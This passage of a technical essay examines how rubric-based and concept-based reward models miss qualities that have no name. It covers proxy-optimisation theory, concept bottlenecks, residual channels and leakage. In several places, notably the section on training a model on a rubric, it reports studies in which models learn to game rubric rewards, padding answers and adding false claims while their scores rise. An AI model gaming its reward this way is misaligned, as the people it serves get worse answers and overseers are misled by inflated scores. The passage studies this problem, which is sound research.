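Such a gap could mean that the researchers had missed some nameable criteria. They searched for criteria with four methods and estimated the value of those they hadn't found. Suppose the last round improves predictions by one point, and a fifth of its proposals are new. If each later round adds a fifth as much as the one before, the later rounds will add 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + …, or 0.25 points in total. The researchers also allowed for a few rare but valuable criteria, removed misleading clues such as the time of a post, and tried judges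 of different sizes. This comes much closer to measuring what words leave out than the comparison of 32 features with a reward model does. Even so, Spangher and colleagues claim only to have ruled out competing explanations, not to have shown that the gap is tacit knowledge.

The gap was larger when more people took part in the judgment, and largest for community votes. Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. Alternatively, averaging many votes may reduce noise, letting the full model detect subtle qualities that a single editor's decision would obscure.

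Literary taste is at least partly shared. *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark for judging stories, cites psychological studies in which expert writers agreed closely in ranking poetry and prose. Agreement on separate criteria can be much lower. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) reports that readers using a Korean writing rubric had a reliability of 0.821 for the total score, where 1 is perfect, but 0.405 for creativity and 0.231 for natural phrasing. Reliability can also be low because the essays differ little on a quality, so these figures don't prove that readers understood the qualities differently. But a reliable total doesn't guarantee that each criterion is reliable. Two formal criteria, on which scores were close to the maximum, accounted for 45 per cent of the language models' lead over students.

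Visual work shows a similar pattern. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), evaluators agreed more about whether a design followed the prompt than about whether it looked good. One evaluator preferred designs with a "sense of life". People who understand and use that phrase may still choose different designs.

The parts of creative work also depend on one another. *Creative Quality Alignment* gives the example of a character's psychology, which affects whether the plot makes sense. Separate marks for character and plot therefore miss how well the two fit together. The paper reports building a detailed tree of criteria for its own annotators and abandoning the approach after it failed.

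Criteria may work better in fiction when a judge uses them to compare stories rather than to score each one. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained a small model to write short stories, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The judge compared stories in pairs on one criterion at a time, and the researchers added a new criterion every 100 training steps. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5 per cent of the time. On a fiction benchmark with GPT-5.2 as the judge, the trained model won 73.9 per cent of comparisons with the original, while a model trained on absolute rubric scores won 57.5 per cent. Because the method changed both how the judge evaluated stories and when criteria were introduced, we can't tell from these two figures how much each change contributed.

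## What optimisation does to whatever the list leaves out

Accuracy on fixed comparisons measures how well a list sorts existing responses. Developers also train models to produce whatever scores highest on a list, and a model trained this way may produce responses unlike any in the test.

Suppose an option's value to someone depends on two attributes, a₁ and a₂, with utility ln a₁ + ln a₂, and the list includes only a₁. The person has compared five options: (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5). The list ranks all ten pairs correctly, because a₂ always rises with a₁. An optimiser then gets 10 units to divide between the attributes and tries to maximise a₁ alone. By the time it reaches (9.9, 0.1), utility is −0.01, which is lower than the utility of 0 at (1, 1), the worst of the original five. So a list that ranks every tested pair correctly can still lead to an outcome worse than any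 option tested.

The harm comes when s competes with the listed qualities for something scarce, such as room on the page or the writer's time. Leaving s off the list is not enough to cause it. If an assistant picks from the eight condolence letters by warmth and brevity, it takes one of the two that are warm and short. One of those two has s, the same share as among all eight, so the reader's average utility rises from 3 to 4.5.

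### Measured and unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom studied this kind of competition in employment in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills on the tests. In the main version of the model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total attention given. Paying more for one task therefore draws attention away from the others. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the weaker the incentive for the measured one should be. Sometimes a fixed wage is best, even when the employer can measure one task well.

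Employers can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, or restrict activities that compete with the work they can't measure.

All this depends on the tasks being substitutes, meaning that effort on one makes effort on another harder. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) contrasts substitutes with complements, where effort on one task makes the other easier. A teacher who learns to explain fractions clearly may also get better at discussing a poem, in which case paying for test scores could improve both.

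### How bad it can get

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a model of a person who works through a robot. It makes these assumptions:

- The world has L attributes, and the person's utility rises with each of them.
- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses some of them up.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't go.
- The robot pursues a proxy, a stand-in for utility that depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each of those. It keeps going until the proxy is as high as possible, or grows without limit.

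If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them slightly, use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute, and get a higher score.

The table shows what happens in the budget example as the robot raises a₁. The last column is for someone else, whose utility is √a₁ + √a₂.

| (a₁, a₂) | ln a₁ + ln a₂ | √a₁ + √a₂ |
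|---|---|---|
| (2, 8) | 2.77 | 4.24 |
| (5, 5) | 3.22 | 4.47 |
| (9, 1) | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| (9.9, 0.1) | −0.01 | 3.46 |
| (9.99, 0.01) | −2.30 | 3.26 |
| (10, 0) | no lower limit | 3.16 |

The paper's main theorem gives the condition under which optimising a proxy can do unlimited harm. The condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact. Loosely, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. If this holds, then for any choice of proxy attributes and any u, however low, fully optimising the proxy leaves utility at u or below, provided an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Compactness is also necessary for this guarantee.

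The logarithmic example fits the theorem if we rewrite each attribute as s = ln a, which has no lower bound. Utility is then s₁ + s₂. Neither s can exceed ln 10, or about 2.30, so keeping utility above u requires keeping both above u − 2.30. The acceptable states therefore lie in a bounded region.

Raising the floor is the simplest way to limit the harm. If something stops a₂ from falling below 1, logarithmic utility can't fall below 2.20. With square-root utility, a floor of zero is high enough, since losing all of a₂ leaves utility only 29 per cent below its maximum. The model gives every attribute some floor, so harm is limited in any one world, but according to the theorem no single limit holds for all worlds.

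Relaxing compactness can help too. If utility is a₁ + a₂ and a₂ can be negative, a robot that wastes nothing can trade one attribute for the other without limit while utility stays at 10. And if a₂ uses none of the budget, the robot gains nothing by reducing it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorem with a site that recommends content. Utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Optimising revenue and engagement raises utility at first, then lowers it. But the formula limits the loss, because pushing diversity below zero would increase the sum of squares again. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement, those two stop at about 7.07 each and the others at zero. Utility ends at 14.1, compared with a maximum of 20.

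The NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) include similar reservations. One reviewer thought that the results depended heavily on the assumptions about everything strictly increasing, and that a hurried reader might overestimate what the paper had shown. Another doubted that a single number could represent human preferences over broad tasks.

Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* and reach a milder conclusion. Their agent's objective combines its score with the true goal. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into unmeasured qualities, which makes the result worse than it could be, but they don't prove that the loss is large. Suppose utility is √a₁ + √a₂ and the agent gives equal weight to that utility and to a score of √a₁. It chooses (8, 2), which gives a utility of 4.24, only 5 per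 cent below the best possible.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows without limit as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a new way. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so evaluators will cover a shrinking share of the qualities that matter. But their proof that the harm also grows relies on an earlier result that doesn't establish this. A small share of the qualities could still account for most of the value.

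### Holding things still, stepping in, or optimising less

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simplest remedy is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute at its starting level. From (5, 4), it could raise a₁ to 6, which increases logarithmic utility from 3.00 to 3.18, and would then have to stop. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that this can require the robot to interfere. If a growing tree's height is not on the list, the robot would have to keep cutting the tree back. The robot also has to know what to keep constant, which is difficult if an attribute is missing because nobody has a word for it.

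Another remedy is for the person to replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time listing the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that add the most utility per unit of resources. In the logarithmic example, sensitivity is 1/a. At (2, 8), it is 0.5 for a₁ and 0.125 for a₂, so the person lists a₁. Utility rises until the robot reaches (5, 5), when the person must stop it. This works if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to react. If it might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

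Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state. At each step, the proxy includes the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others constant. But as a reviewer objected, working out the sensitivities requires the true utility function, and someone who had that could give it to the robot directly.

The letter reader could still use part of this remedy by comparing successive drafts and stopping the assistant when they noticed the letters getting worse. But they couldn't tell it to work on s next unless it had something like a residual channel for qualities without names.

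A cruder approach is to optimise less. Capping a₁ at 5 leaves 5 units for a₂ without anyone naming a₂, although the robot still needs a reason to spend them there. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a general version of this idea. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. Even with little information, though, some proxy lets a sufficiently constrained agent improve on the present.

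How far a score can safely be optimised also depends on how common large errors in it are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds that if very large discrepancies between a score and the true goal are common enough, the highest scores mostly reflect the discrepancy, and further optimisation becomes useless or even harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that optimisation remains useful when extreme values of the goal itself are more common than extreme discrepancies.

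### Training a model on a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues looked for these effects in practice. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, using another model to check its answers against a rubric for each question. Scores can rise for bad reasons if the checker credits an answer for a criterion it doesn't meet, or if the rubric omits something important.

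Using a better checker mostly fixed the false credits. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

But a better checker can't make up for what a rubric omits. To measure quality without the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues showed the three stronger models each medical question with two answers, one from before training and one from after training with GPT-OSS-120B, and had them rate both from 1 to 7.

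| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of the questions, but judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent.

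The researchers then classified 12,956 criteria from 500 of the rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, had 90.2 per cent of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content had 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims.

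This looks like the budget example, with completeness as a₁ and conciseness as a₂. But the qualities that declined all have ordinary names, and the researchers gave those names to the judges, so the study provides no evidence about qualities like s. The judges' instructions also said that a long list with several errors should score lower than a shorter, accurate answer, which may have counted against the trained model. No human made the overall comparison. Nobody trained a model on rebalanced rubrics, so the link between the rubrics' imbalance and the decline is only a correlation.

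On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell less, from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5 per cent of their weight on things to avoid. But those rubrics were not used to train the model or produce these ratings, so their balance can't explain the smaller fall.

### Making criteria depend on one another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* finds the same reversal but attributes much of it to adding up the criteria. It trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on medical rubrics and measured both coverage, the score on HealthBench's rubrics for individual questions, and appropriateness, the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on. Training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied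 with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in text.

When a reward is the sum of equally weighted criteria, the same improvement earns the same reward whether the criterion is easy or difficult. Suppose a model gets an emergency referral right 20 per cent of the time and mentions drinking water 50 per cent of the time, independently, and each adds 0.5 to the reward. Improving either by 50 percentage points raises the expected reward by 0.25, so the reward doesn't favour learning the harder task, the referral. If the model instead earns a reward of 1 only when it does both, the expected reward starts at 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Always mentioning water then adds only 0.10, while getting the referral right 70 per cent of the time adds 0.25.

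The paper's repair groups criteria in this way, rewrites each group as a single description, and ends it with a failure clause, a sentence naming something, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit for the whole group. Before training, the researchers edited answers to see how each reward would score the changes. Under the weighted sum, recommending an unjustified, risky test did not lower the score. It lowered the score by 1.4 points with grouping alone and by 5.8 points with the full repair.

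| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with a tighter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One rating for the whole original list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

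The full repair recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost. With a model twice the size, it scored 45.8, against 29.5 for the weighted sum. Failure clauses contributed 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. Asking a judge for one rating of the whole list worked equally well without failure clauses, so most of the benefit seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately.

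The groups themselves still add up, so padding still pays. Answers from the repaired model averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

Fine-tuning the model to imitate example answers released with the rubrics worked better than any of these rewards. It raised appropriateness to 66.3, above the untrained model's score. Good examples can teach a model qualities that nobody listed. The method also had drawbacks, including a 12-point drop on a science test for the larger model.

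The effect also varied by subject. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The paper has no explanation for this.

### Whether prohibitions are easier to list

A failure clause is a prohibition, and Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that people can in principle list all their prohibitions but not all their positive wants. What makes an answer better depends on context and on many interacting qualities, whereas errors are discrete and people can check each one separately. Each new prohibition also shrinks the set of permitted answers, until nearly anything left is acceptable.

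This can't be literally true, because every want is also a prohibition. Wanting a letter to have s means rejecting letters that lack it, so a reader who can't state the want can't state the prohibition either.

Cheng could limit the claim to checkable errors, such as false statements, but there are infinitely many false statements. "Say nothing false" covers them all in three words, just as "be helpful" covers many wants, and both rules rely on a grader who can apply them. Many prohibitions also depend on context. For example, it is wrong to reveal a patient's diagnosis to a stranger, but it may be necessary to tell the patient's doctor. Cheng also cites Karl Popper's point that one counterexample can refute a universal claim, while no number of confirming cases can prove it. That point is about evidence and doesn't limit the number of ways to be wrong.

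Prohibitions alone also permit useless answers. An empty reply contains no errors, and a rule against unhelpful replies would reintroduce helpfulness as a positive goal. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to define by what to avoid, and recommends prohibitions mainly for safety, accuracy and consistency.

The paper reports no new experiments. It cites a finding that training a model only by penalising wrong answers in mathematics can match standard methods. But mathematical answers can be checked against a known solution, so nobody had to list the possible mistakes.

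Mahmoud and colleagues claim the opposite, that listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Their figures for rubric weights show what rubric writers usually do, which may not be the best they could do.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. Each of its 169 tasks asks for a conclusion that the supplied documents can't support, and has a certificate listing the claims an answer must not make and what an honest answer must do. In a task about vitamin D, an early certificate guarded against overclaiming in only one direction, so a confident answer that vitamin D does not reduce mortality passed, although the evidence was insufficient to say. The researchers had to extend the certificate after seeing this answer, much as developers add criteria while grading.

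Such lists can work well once they are complete enough. Qin and colleagues had a model write answers that would score as highly as possible on each rubric, honest or not. Depending on which of 11 language models had written the rubrics, the answer violated the certificate and still scored at least as well as an honest one on 8 to 26 per cent of 150 tasks. Rubrics based on the certificates never failed in this way on 45 of the hardest tasks. The test favoured the certificates, because they also defined which answers counted as dishonest. Still, the result suggests that people can cover most of the failures in a narrow task after studying examples of them.

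A prohibition can also help when the list is incomplete. In the budget example, a rule that a₂ must not fall below 1 limits the loss without anyone having to say how much a₂ is worth compared with a₁. But someone must be able to name a₂, or at least recognise when there is too little of it.

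## Adding a channel for what has no name

A designer who suspects that a list of concepts is incomplete can add a residual channel, which lets the model use missing information without anyone having to name it. The model then scores each option using both the named concepts and anything else that helps predict the right answer, which the residual channel carries. Most research on this design uses image classifiers, whose answers researchers can check against known labels. Research on reward models is newer, and there is much less of it.

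### What a strict bottleneck costs

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. In a bird classifier of this kind, one network takes a photograph and estimates the probability of each concept, such as black wings or a hooked beak. A second network predicts the species from those estimates alone. Developers can train the two networks independently, in sequence or jointly.

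The design lets people intervene. If the first network wrongly predicts black wings, a person can correct that value, and the second network then recomputes the species. Interventions can also supply facts that the model has trouble detecting. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who marks bone spurs as present in an X-ray before the model makes its prediction.

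The counting limit on finite lists applies here because two photographs with the same concept values must get the same answer. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes that form 20 groups of five. The researchers used the groups as the concepts. Someone who knows only a photograph's group will guess its class correctly one time in five. The bottleneck model was right 11 per cent of the time on its own and 20 per cent, exactly the limit, when the researchers supplied the correct groups.

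*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on two datasets with shortened concept lists. It cut the list from 112 concepts to 22 for 200 bird species, and from 85 to 9 for 50 kinds of animal. The table shows how often each model was right. Concept embeddings are one way of adding a channel.

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
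|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network without concepts | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Strict bottleneck | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Concept embeddings | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Linear classifier that gets the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

The animal list is too short. Even with the true values of all nine concepts, a linear classifier is much less accurate than the ordinary network. By contrast, the true values of the 22 bird concepts would identify the species more reliably than the ordinary network does from the photograph, so the strict bottleneck must be losing accuracy by misjudging the concepts. With all 112 concepts, where one can make up for a mistake in another, the same kind of model was right 69.6 per cent of the time. So the accuracy a bottleneck loses is a poor measure of what its concepts leave out.

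### Ways to add the channel

The simplest hybrid, which Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou proposed in their work on post-hoc concept bottleneck models, adds the output of an interpretable rule applied to the concepts to the output of a residual predictor that uses the internal representation of an already trained network. For the letter reader, the total would be 2w + b + r, where r depends on the whole letter and ideally equals 3s.

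Concept-residual models instead feed the concept values and some unnamed numbers into one network, which can combine them in any way. Concept embedding models put the channel inside each concept's representation. They compute two lists of numbers for every concept, one for its presence and one for its absence, and blend them according to how likely the concept is. Both lists depend on the input, so two equally warm letters can have different lists for "warm", and the difference can encode s.

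Nothing in these designs restricts the channel to what the concepts lack. The additive hybrid, for example, predicts the reader's choices perfectly if the concept part is 2w + b and the channel is 3s, but also if the concept part is always zero and the channel is 2w + b + 3s. No number of comparisons could distinguish the two versions, but in the second the concepts contribute nothing, so correcting "warm" would have no effect on the score.

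### Switching the channel off

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a way to tell such versions apart. They first write all the hybrids in one form:

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c, z)

Here x is the input, c the concept values, z the contents of the channel and y the answer. The sum runs over every possible c and z. The hybrids differ in the form of z and in how the last term turns c and z into an answer.

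Debot and Marra switch the channel off by replacing p(z|x) with p(z), a distribution that is the same for every input. They get p(z) either by averaging over the training data or by learning it. The model still receives a z and runs as usual, but z no longer contains any information about the input. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs on which the model gives the same answer with the channel on and off.

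Suppose a model has to pick out the letters worth four points or more to the reader, and computes 2w + b + z for each letter. With the channel on, z = 3s, and the model correctly keeps three of the eight letters. With the channel off, z is fixed at its average, 1.5, so the model keeps the two letters that are both warm and short. The two modes agree on five of the eight letters, a score of 62.5 per cent.

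The channel was right in all three disagreements, so a low score does not show that a model is inaccurate. The two modes can also agree often by chance. If each answered "yes" to a random 90 per cent of inputs, independently of the other, they would agree 82 per cent of the time.

The score is an estimate from a sample, and the paper gets its margin of error wrong. It gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 58 to 62 per cent for a score of 60 per cent on 1,000 test cases. Hoeffding's inequality, which Debot and Marra cite for this, bounds the chance that an estimate from n independent cases is off by ε or more:

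P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 0.043. The interval runs from 55.7 to 64.3 per cent. Narrowing the margin to two percentage points would take about 4,600 cases.

Debot and Marra also turn the comparison into a training penalty. The usual objective rewards a model for correct answers and correct concepts. They subtract from it β times a measure of how much the model's probabilities differ with the channel on and off. Raising β makes the model depend less on the channel but may reduce its accuracy.

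### What the channel gets used for

Debot and Marra tested five kinds of hybrid on two sets of images. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, labeled for attributes such as blond hair. The models had to predict three of the labels, "male", "young" and "attractive", from the rest, which don't fully determine them. In MNIST-Addition, the task is to add two handwritten digits. The concepts are the identities of the digits, which fully determine the sum.

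Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the channel in both cases, including MNIST-Addition models flexible enough to compute the sum from the concepts. With the penalty, the flexible models stayed accurate and hardly used the channel.

On CelebA, relying on the channel sometimes improved accuracy very little. The most accurate linear model was right 84.94 per cent of the time without the penalty and 84.75 per cent with it. The penalty shifted many of the model's largest weights for "young" from unnamed numbers in the channel to concepts such as grey hair.

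Linear models did worse on MNIST-Addition, where they could be accurate or independent of the channel, but not both. To recognise a sum of 9, a linear model must score the pairs (0, 9) and (9, 0) above some threshold, and (0, 0) and (9, 9) below it. The first two scores must therefore add up to more than twice the threshold, and the last two to less. But each digit in each position adds a fixed number of points, so the two totals are always equal. The models overcame this limit by using the channel to carry combinations of digits.

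The letters whose length should suit their warmth pose the same problem. A linear reward model with a residual channel would use the channel to represent "the length suits the warmth", even though anyone can say that in words. So heavy use of a channel is weak evidence that people want something they can't name. Developers should first try a better rule for combining the concepts they have. When Debot and Marra supplied rules from a decision tree to a model that applies logical rules, the model became almost perfectly accurate on MNIST-Addition with almost no help from the channel.

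### Leakage

A model can also develop a hidden channel that nobody designed. Suppose a strict bottleneck expresses warmth as a number from 0 to 1, and training treats any number on the right side of 0.5 as nearly good enough. The model might then settle on these values:

| Letter | Predicted warmth |
|---|---|
| Warm, with s | 0.9 |
| Warm, without s | 0.6 |
| Cool, with s | 0.4 |
| Cool, without s | 0.1 |

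Every prediction is correct as a statement about warmth, but the number also encodes s, which the second network can use. This is leakage, meaning that a concept's predicted value contains information beyond the concept's stated meaning. Leakage makes the model more accurate but makes interventions unreliable. If a person checks a warm letter without s and confirms the model's prediction that it is warm by setting the value to 1, the second network will add three points as if the letter had s.

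Rounding every prediction to 0 or 1 stops this kind of leakage, and Debot and Marra did so in their experiments. But rounding also removes information that the model may need when its concept list is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that lists are nearly always incomplete in practice and that some leakage is therefore benign, as long as correcting concepts still improves the answers. To encourage this, training should also penalize errors the model makes after someone sets every concept to its true value. Espinosa Zarlenga counts residual channels as a form of leakage, so the argument also applies to them.

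One objection is that users can't reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concept values. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts prevents this for any model, leaky or not. The reply seems to confuse explaining the model's answer with explaining the correct answer. A strict bottleneck's answer follows from its concept values even when that answer is wrong, so a user can at least see how the model went wrong.

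### Corrections that leave the channel behind

A residual channel can also prevent an intervention from fully correcting a mistake. For example, a model might predict that a letter full of affectionate phrases is warm, but the reader recognises it as sarcastic. When the reader corrects the prediction, the letter loses two points. But if the residual channel added another point for the same phrases, that point stays, because the correction doesn't change the channel.

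A correction can even make a right answer wrong. Suppose a model accepts warm letters and rejects cool ones unless the channel contains an instruction to do the reverse. The model mistakes a good but cool letter for a warm one and accepts it, because the channel contains no such instruction. If someone then corrects the prediction to "cool", the channel doesn't change, so the model rejects the letter.

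Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that harm of this sort has no upper limit, even in models that very nearly meet two conditions Espinosa Zarlenga proposed for benign leakage. The conditions are that the channel contains all the relevant information the concepts lack, and that the information about each concept stays in that concept's own value. The proof uses specially constructed cases, so it establishes that such harm is possible but not how often it occurs.

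Their experiments give a better idea of how often corrections cause harm. Corrections tended to do more harm in models with less complete lists of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga's training method reduced the harm when the researchers corrected every concept, but not reliably when they corrected only some, as people normally would with a model that has hundreds of concepts. Verghese and colleagues therefore penalise any step in a series of corrections that makes the answer worse. Using both penalties made harm from partial corrections much rarer and smaller, with little effect on accuracy.

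### Separating the channel from the concepts

If stale information is the problem, one remedy is to keep information about the concepts out of the channel. Zabounidis and colleagues compared three ways to do this. Whitening rescales the concept and channel values so that they are uncorrelated. A correlation penalty discourages correlation during training. The third method penalises an estimate of mutual information. Mutual information is zero only if the concepts and the channel are independent, so this penalty can also reduce dependence that a correlation misses.

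The researchers then tested each model with the correct concepts, with the concepts of another randomly chosen image, and with the channel scrambled. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on CIFAR-100, where the concepts are the 20 groups.

| Model | Own predictions | Correct concepts | Another image's concepts | Scrambled channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck | 11 | 20 | 1 | – |
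| Channel, no separation | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |
| Correlation penalty | 60 | 73 | 59 | 2 |
| Whitening | 60 | 68 | 59 | 2 |
| Mutual information penalty | 60 | 83 | 8 | 11 |

Correct groups raised the accuracy of the model without separation by 12 points, but wrong groups lowered it by only one point, so the channel must also have contained most of the information about the group. The 12-point gain therefore doesn't show that the model used its concepts properly. With the mutual information penalty, accuracy collapsed when the groups were wrong, as it should when a model relies on its concepts. Scrambling that model's channel reduced its accuracy to 11 per cent, the same as the strict bottleneck's.

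Testing a model only with correct concepts can therefore hide the problem. On the full list of bird concepts, the whitened model and the model with the mutual information penalty were both right 96 per cent of the time when given correct concepts. When given another bird's concepts, the whitened model was still right 60 per cent of the time, and the model with the penalty 19 per cent. The penalty lowered ordinary accuracy on birds by about three points.

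Debot and Marra point out that separating a channel from the concepts doesn't make a model rely on the concepts. A channel can be completely independent of them and still determine most of the answers. It can also duplicate them harmlessly if the model doesn't use it.

For preferences, separation can also distort the weights on the named concepts. Suppose three-quarters of warm letters have s but only one-quarter of cool letters do. A linear model whose channel must be uncorrelated with warmth can put only e, the part of s that warmth doesn't predict, in the channel. Since s = 1/4 + w/2 + e, the reader's 3s becomes 0.75 + 1.5w + 3e. The model has to add the 1.5 to warmth's weight to keep its scores right. An overseer who read the weights would conclude that warmth is worth 3.5 points to the reader, when it is worth 2.

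Marcou and colleagues take the opposite approach. They let the channel depend on the concepts and use that dependence to update it. For each image, their model predicts a joint normal distribution over the concept values and the channel values, including the covariances between them. When someone corrects the concepts, the model recalculates the channel with the standard formula for a conditional mean:

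new channel mean = μᵣ + Σᵣ꜀ Σ꜀꜀⁻¹ (corrected concepts − μ꜀)

The μ terms are the values predicted before the correction. Σᵣ꜀ contains the covariances between the channel and the concepts, and Σ꜀꜀ contains those among the concepts. Suppose there is one concept and one channel value, each with a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6. Correcting the concept down by 3 then lowers the expected channel value by 1.8. In the sarcastic letter, correcting "warm" would therefore also reduce the credit that the affectionate phrases received through the channel.

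Without any corrections, this model was right 68.2 per cent of the time on the shortened bird list and 91.8 per cent on the shortened animal list, 20.3 and 23.6 points better than the strict bottleneck. When the researchers corrected all 22 bird concepts, its accuracy passed 90 per cent. A linear classifier given the true concepts reaches only 84.9 per cent, so the channel must have added information that the concepts lacked.

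Without Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, the effect of corrections also depended on the size of the channel. Corrections improved the model's answers when the channel had 20 values, but with 500 values, accuracy hardly changed however many concepts the researchers corrected. With the training, corrections improved accuracy at both sizes.

The main experiments vary the training method and the channel size but don't switch off the updating, so it is hard to say how much the updating contributes. Marcou and colleagues also warn that the model may learn only small covariances within each image, in which case a correction would barely affect the channel.

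### Reward models with named and unnamed parts

All these results come from image labels. A bird's species doesn't depend on who is looking at it, so a channel that improves accuracy has picked up something relevant. But a channel that predicts people's choices better may have learned s, and it may also have learned that people favour whichever option is on the right.

Reward models in current use range from those that give a single unnamed score to those that score several named objectives, according to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying them. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) presents a strict bottleneck model, which scores a response on ten concepts, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety. A second component reads the prompt and weights each concept, and the reward is the weighted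 sum. Safety could therefore count for more in a question about medicines than in a request for a limerick.

Labelling every pair of responses on ten concepts is expensive, so the researchers mainly studied which labels to collect first. The model's concept predictions improved faster when they chose the labels they expected to reduce its uncertainty the most than when they chose labels at random. Its accuracy in predicting preferences was about the same either way.

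The experiment can't show whether ten concepts are enough to represent what people want. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and the researchers computed the "preferences" as a weighted sum of those labels, so nothing could be missing from the list. The same data could still be useful for testing residual channels. Researchers could hide one of the ten concepts from the model, add a residual channel, and see whether it recovers the hidden concept or just duplicates the other nine.

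A design from robotics comes closer to the letter reader's situation. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) assumes that the true reward is the sum of a prior reward, which someone can state in advance, and a residual learned from people's comparisons. The reader would state 2w + b, and the comparisons would teach the model 3s. The combined reward would then correctly rank letter B above letter A. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes a similar system called CoRe, which adds a term based on a vision-language model's preferences to a reward written as code.

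Fixing the stated part in advance removes some of the ambiguity of the additive hybrid, since the concept part can no longer shrink to zero. Some ambiguity remains because the residual network in *Residual Reward Models* also receives the value of the prior reward as an input, so it could learn to subtract that value and substitute a different reward. If the comparisons contradict what the person said, the learned reward will follow the comparisons.

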